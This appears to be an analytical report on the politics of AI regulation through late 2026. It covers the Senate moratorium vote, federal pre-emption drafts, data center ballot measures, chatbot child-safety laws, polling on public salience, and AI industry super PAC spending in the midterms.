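The opponents had little in common. They included nearly all Democrats, most state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, the country music industry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. The compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and performers' voices, as long as those laws did not place an "undue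 or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition would cancel out the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after the two senators announced it and moved to strike the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That result makes the senators look far more united than they were. Democrats had 47 votes, so they needed only four Republicans to win. Once Blackburn had dropped her support and others were ready to follow, the remaining Republicans had nothing to gain from voting for a losing moratorium. Cruz voted to strike it too. The vote shows that at least four Republicans opposed the moratorium and that almost nobody wanted to be seen defending it once it was going to lose, but it does not show that 99 senators favored regulating AI.

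Polls played some part. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* quotes James Steyer, who runs that children's advocacy group, giving three reasons to remove the moratorium. He argued that it did not belong in a budget bill and that it would leave families without any protection. His third reason was the group's own poll, conducted by the Republican firm Echelon Insights.

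Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, because opponents can each have a different reason while supporters have to agree on a text. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked Governor Newsom to veto it. WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan* reported that in January 2026 she also opposed overriding state AI laws "while here in Congress, we do nothing". These positions are consistent, but a legislator who holds both can be relied on to vote against pre-empting state laws and might not vote for a particular safety law.

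### Pre-emption since the vote

Republicans kept pushing for pre-emption after the defeat. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating similar language again by November 2025. They failed to get it into the annual defense bill, and President Trump turned to executive power. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes what followed. A December 11 order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's.

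None of these steps repeals a state law, because only Congress or a court can do that, but they may have had an effect in Colorado. The state passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires companies to give notice. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, since Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the original.

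In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, the draft would override state laws on developing AI models, though not laws on how people use them, for three years. It would displace California's SB 53 but borrowed that law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

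The draft also went further than California by requiring audits of the leading companies twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On July 23, the sponsors introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees that day. This narrower bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

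Senators were working on a stronger bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block dangerous models, and override state laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (IAPP, 2026) repeats a report that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, largely motivated the talks. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

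The resignation is hard to call a crisis, since it harmed nobody, but it apparently brought the Republican majority leader, John Thune, into negotiations on AI safety. No law resulted. As of late September, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the elections, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no pre-emption law, and every pending bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. This would answer the main objection to the June draft, which Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". It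 would also give companies much less of what they want from a federal law. Democrats will also need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, unless they can find two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

AI also came up in the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority, although almost no voter names it as the country's main problem. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, complaining that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and asking for a plan for "responsible regulation" from the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Candidate Chris Van Hollen replied with proposals for mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026). Hickenlooper's reason was partly electoral, however. He called the two years before the presidential election an "audition", so these senators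 may be acting on how important they expect AI to be to voters by 2028.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, without a disaster or public campaign to prompt it. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation on becoming the Commission's president in 2019, an expert group had drafted ethical guidelines, and officials wanted to prevent member states from passing 27 different laws. American companies likewise complain about the prospect of 50 different state laws. The Commission had to write rules to give businesses a single set, but Congress can forbid states to regulate AI without writing any rules itself.

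ChatGPT did change the law. The original proposal had said almost nothing about general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added rules for them in 2023. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, but the final act kept the rules in a weaker form. It took effect in August 2024, and most of its duties were set to apply later, in stages.

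Industry had more success after the law passed. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. After complaints from companies and several governments, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them, and EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. Few voters follow the timetable for technical standards, so this was quiet politics in Culpepper's sense.

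Britain has public support for AI regulation but no AI law. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Labour had promised that year to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and it won a large majority. Ministers then put off the bill several times, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and promised to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

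Britain is harder for the optimists to explain than the United States. A British government with a large majority can pass nearly any bill it likes, so the many ways of blocking a law in Washington don't explain Britain's delay. Ministers delayed AI regulation because they cared more about other things, and voters didn't punish them for it.

### How advocacy groups work

Advocacy groups try to make up for missing voter pressure by doing much of a legislator's work. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write the text, finding witnesses and lobbying for votes. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. After the veto, its policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in Wiener's press release that the bill had "inspired a national movement".

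Groups also commission polls for use at particular moments. When Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute published *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, in which 65% supported the existing bill and 25% opposed it. Legislators accepted many of the changes anyway. After Newsom vetoed the bill, another sponsor released a statement titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Newsom faced no obvious consequences for ignoring that support.

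Pressure on a single legislator may work better. In the week of the June 2026 draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. By November she had moved to supporting floor pre-emption, in which federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. Her party had been hostile to the draft and had won the House, and these are at least as likely to have changed her mind, but the advertisements targeted someone who could change the bill.

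### Is low salience an advantage?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks advocates are often wrong to want voters to care more about AI, as most do. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, the public mood about the economy or big technology companies will shape policy more than the details of the technology do. Politicians attach AI to causes they already have, as Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations, did when he came to support a pause. Policy made this way may be good enough for welfare spending after job losses, which could never pass without public pressure, but it is dangerous for safety rules on advanced models, where Leicht thinks a clumsy rule can be worse than none. For example, a heavy-handed law could lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less control over them.

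Leicht therefore wants industry and safety advocates to settle such rules quietly and even spend their political money on keeping politicians away from the subject for a while. Leicht admits to being troubled by the democratic objection, but answers that voters can judge the results later. The moratorium fight supports part of the argument. Attention brought together a coalition big enough to stop a bill, but its members have not agreed on what to pass instead.

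One objection is that companies have no reason to compromise on issues they usually win, unless voters start to care. Leicht answers that if companies refuse a moderate law now, angry voters may give them a much worse one later. This answer concedes much of the objection, because it relies on the threat of public attention, and that threat is believable only if somebody is working to make AI a voting issue.

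SB 53 fits both sides of the argument. It passed with little public attention, after experts had narrowed it and a leading company had endorsed it, as Leicht would recommend. But it left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability that companies had fought in SB 1047. Companies might never have accepted even this milder bill if SB 1047 had not nearly become law.

Companies do have one reason to bargain that doesn't depend on voters. State laws are a nuisance to them, and a federal law could override those laws, which may be part of why OpenAI was lobbying Congress to act in September. Each new state law makes a federal override more valuable to the companies and lets Congress ask for more in return, such as audits or a power to block dangerous models. If the courts strike down the state laws first, the companies will have much less reason to bargain.

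## The case that everyday costs and harms will make AI a voting issue

Companies have reason to fear voters only if voters can become angry about AI. Some campaigners and pollsters think voters already are, because of electricity bills, insecure jobs and children harmed by chatbots. These problems build up gradually and reach people who never think about AI policy, so voters can become angry without a disaster. The elections of November 2026 were the first real test of this idea. The results supported it strongly in local votes on data centers and much less in races for Congress.

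### Votes against data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are the part of the industry that people can see from their homes. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed a new one in their area and 21% supported it. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by June and July, 61% were opposed and 14% were in favor. Opposition among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%.

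On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot contests on data centers, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40. That side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Elsewhere, voters passed 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in their favor (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The 27 included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding and changed no law.

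These places were not representative of the country. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio alone had 21 of the contests, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote when residents are already upset about a project. Some developers also don't campaign against the measures. In Monterey Park, California, the company behind a proposed data center withdrew before residents voted for a ban, and nobody formally opposed the measure, according to Governing. The local results therefore probably overstate how strong the opposition is, though national polling also shows opposition.

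Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found by contrast that AI had driven very few votes. It was "literally the bottom option at one percent", he said in a discussion described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

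Both results can be right because a ballot measure covers only one issue. Someone can choose a senator because of grocery prices and then vote to ban data centers further down the same ballot. A majority that gives an issue low priority can therefore win a referendum on it easily and still have no effect on who goes to Congress.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win seats in Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made the issue central to his Senate campaign, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", and won. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, and a national swing against the president's party explains all of these results more simply. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her opponent "Data Center Darline", won by 4.4 percentage points. If 1% of voters switched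 to Andrews because of AI, that would account for only two points of her margin. AI could have mattered more there than in the country as a whole, but about 2.2% of voters would have had to switch because of it to decide the race.

Politicians may respond to the anger even if it decides few elections. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. But he had not seen their private polling and was guessing at their reasons.

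### From buildings to safety rules

Opposition to data centers may not turn into support for regulating AI itself. Annenberg's two surveys give the best evidence, because 1,241 people answered both. Opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points in four months. The share who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise. The surveys give no sign that one attitude is influencing the other, though they don't rule out a connection, since many of the new opponents may already have wanted regulation.

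The ballot measures dealt with land, electricity and water. Several Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and another now requires developers to offer financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. A company could answer most of these complaints by paying for its own power or building somewhere else, but neither would make its models safer.

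Some evidence points the other way. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some apparently wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that wider fears about AI affect how people see the buildings. If so, a skilled politician could connect the buildings to those fears. But before the election, the closest Congress came to responding to the anger was a weak measure on electricity costs, as one would expect if legislators took voters' complaints literally.

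### Chatbots and children

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether they were responsible.

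State laws followed quickly. In May 2025, New York passed a law that requires companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, to have a way of responding to users who talk about suicide. That October, California passed a similar law, SB 243, which Garcia had campaigned for. It also requires operators to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and it lets people who have been harmed sue. On the day he signed it, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. He had likewise vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the milder SB 53.

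Each death fits the definition of a focusing event in that it was sudden and terrible, and legislators learned of it from the news at the same time as the public. But the public learned of each death only months later, when the parents sued, and the pressure came from several cases over more than a year. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only with the news stories of late August 2025. SB 243 was introduced that January, so the surge in public interest cannot have prompted the bill.

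These are best read as small focusing events. They partly support the crisis theory, because vivid harm changed policy when years of favorable polls had not. But if events this small count, the theory no longer requires anything on the scale of a nuclear accident, and one family's lawsuit can be enough.

Congress has done less about chatbots than the states have. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. It did not become law before the midterms. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in April 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Teenage victims had campaigned for that law, and it passed almost unanimously.

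Harm to children therefore moves legislators more reliably than any other AI issue. Even politicians who want to override state AI laws exempt child-safety laws, as Senator Cruz did in the 2025 moratorium compromise and President Trump did in his order that December. The exemption may not help other AI regulation, because a company that accepts rules on children's chatbots can present itself as regulated while it keeps fighting outside audits of its most powerful models.

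### Jobs, and whether messages make people act

In Annenberg's first survey, 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In the second, 58% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. These fears affect far more households than chatbot suicides do, but have led to fewer laws. One reason is that there is no agreed remedy. Mamo said that Democrats don't yet have "a robust policy response", and pointed out that it is hard even to tell when automation caused a layoff.

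*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether politicians could mobilize people over jobs. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read one of three made-up statements by a politician, and the rest read none. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs from automation and AI, the pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether respondents would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements.

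Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |

The paper's title, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the pessimistic one, which is the closest to what a campaigner for regulation would say. The introduction does limit the claim to statements that are not pessimistic. The result is still discouraging for campaigners, because the pessimistic statement persuaded more people that government should act without making them more willing to act themselves.

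About 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Signing meant following a link to another website at the end of a long survey, so the 3% probably understates real commitment, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat stated willingness as action. The researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read. When they surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. A single statement from a politician is a weak test of a theory about years of rising bills and lost jobs, and the survey came before most of the fight over data centers.

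Trippenbach and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of human extinction, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to things that could happen to them. To test this, in October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about threats to humanity's survival did worst.

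This method shows only which messages people prefer over the others. Even the best of 18 messages could fail to get anyone to write to a legislator, and the experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that a message about jobs might fail in this way. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their own focus groups, where people cared a lot about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, not a political matter.

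The advice also assumes that concern about jobs or children will lead to rules against catastrophic risks. The chatbot laws give little support for that, since they address chatbots, not catastrophic risks. Warnings of catastrophe may also work better on legislators than on the public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction, senators reportedly began negotiating a law on the subject, though hardly any voters were demanding one. Campaigners may need different arguments for legislators and the public.

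### What the super PACs bought

The AI industry spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

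A tracker by Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White's newsletter, puts Leading the Future's election spending at $37.6 million and Public First's at $23.3 million, though late filings could raise both totals. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Leading the Future and groups that favor regulation spent on opposite sides in at least three races.

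| Race | Leading the Future | Pro-regulation groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout, in the general election | Don Davis (Democrat) |

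Public First was the pro-regulation spender in New York and Florida, and it lost both races despite spending more. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the pro-regulation money in North Carolina came from the Guardrails Alliance, a separate group of workers and activists.

The New York primary took more than a third of the two networks' spending. Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear success for the industry. Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation, and some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his past work for the data company Palantir rather than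 over AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, the advocate who had worked on SB 1047, argued that the attacks had helped Bores come within a few thousand votes of winning.

In the general election, party mattered more than AI money. Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat in Florida, but two of its committees spent $4.8 million on the losing Republican in South Carolina. Public First helped unseat a Republican in Colorado, but the Republican it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November. Democrats won all of these races and the one in North Carolina.

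Win rates are also poor evidence. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by July. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such numbers are misleading because super PACs give modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which buys goodwill and makes the committee look powerful. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

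Public opinion seems to have limited what the AI industry could do with its money, even though few people voted on AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have been saving money for later fights, but a committee that expects its support to help a candidate doesn't usually hold back in the closest races.

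### Which party would gain

If AI does become a voting issue, voters may come to trust one party more than the other to handle it. Neither party has a clear lead yet. Democrats were ahead by only two points in the AP-NORC poll, which let people say they trusted neither party. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump, and Democrats and Republicans differed least on AI regulation. The gap was still 65 points, so partisanship on AI is already strong, even if it is weaker than on immigration or the economy.

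Officials divide in a similar way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republicans moved toward majority support after the release of ChatGPT. Some Republicans have since defied their party's leaders. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency, and he went on to win his state senate race in June. Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centers.

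If AI becomes more important to voters, regulation could lose its bipartisan support. Once candidates start winning votes on AI, each party has a reason to show how it differs from the other, and Republican voters may begin to see regulation as a Democratic cause. The issue would then get more attention, but supporters of AI rules would have fewer allies in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.
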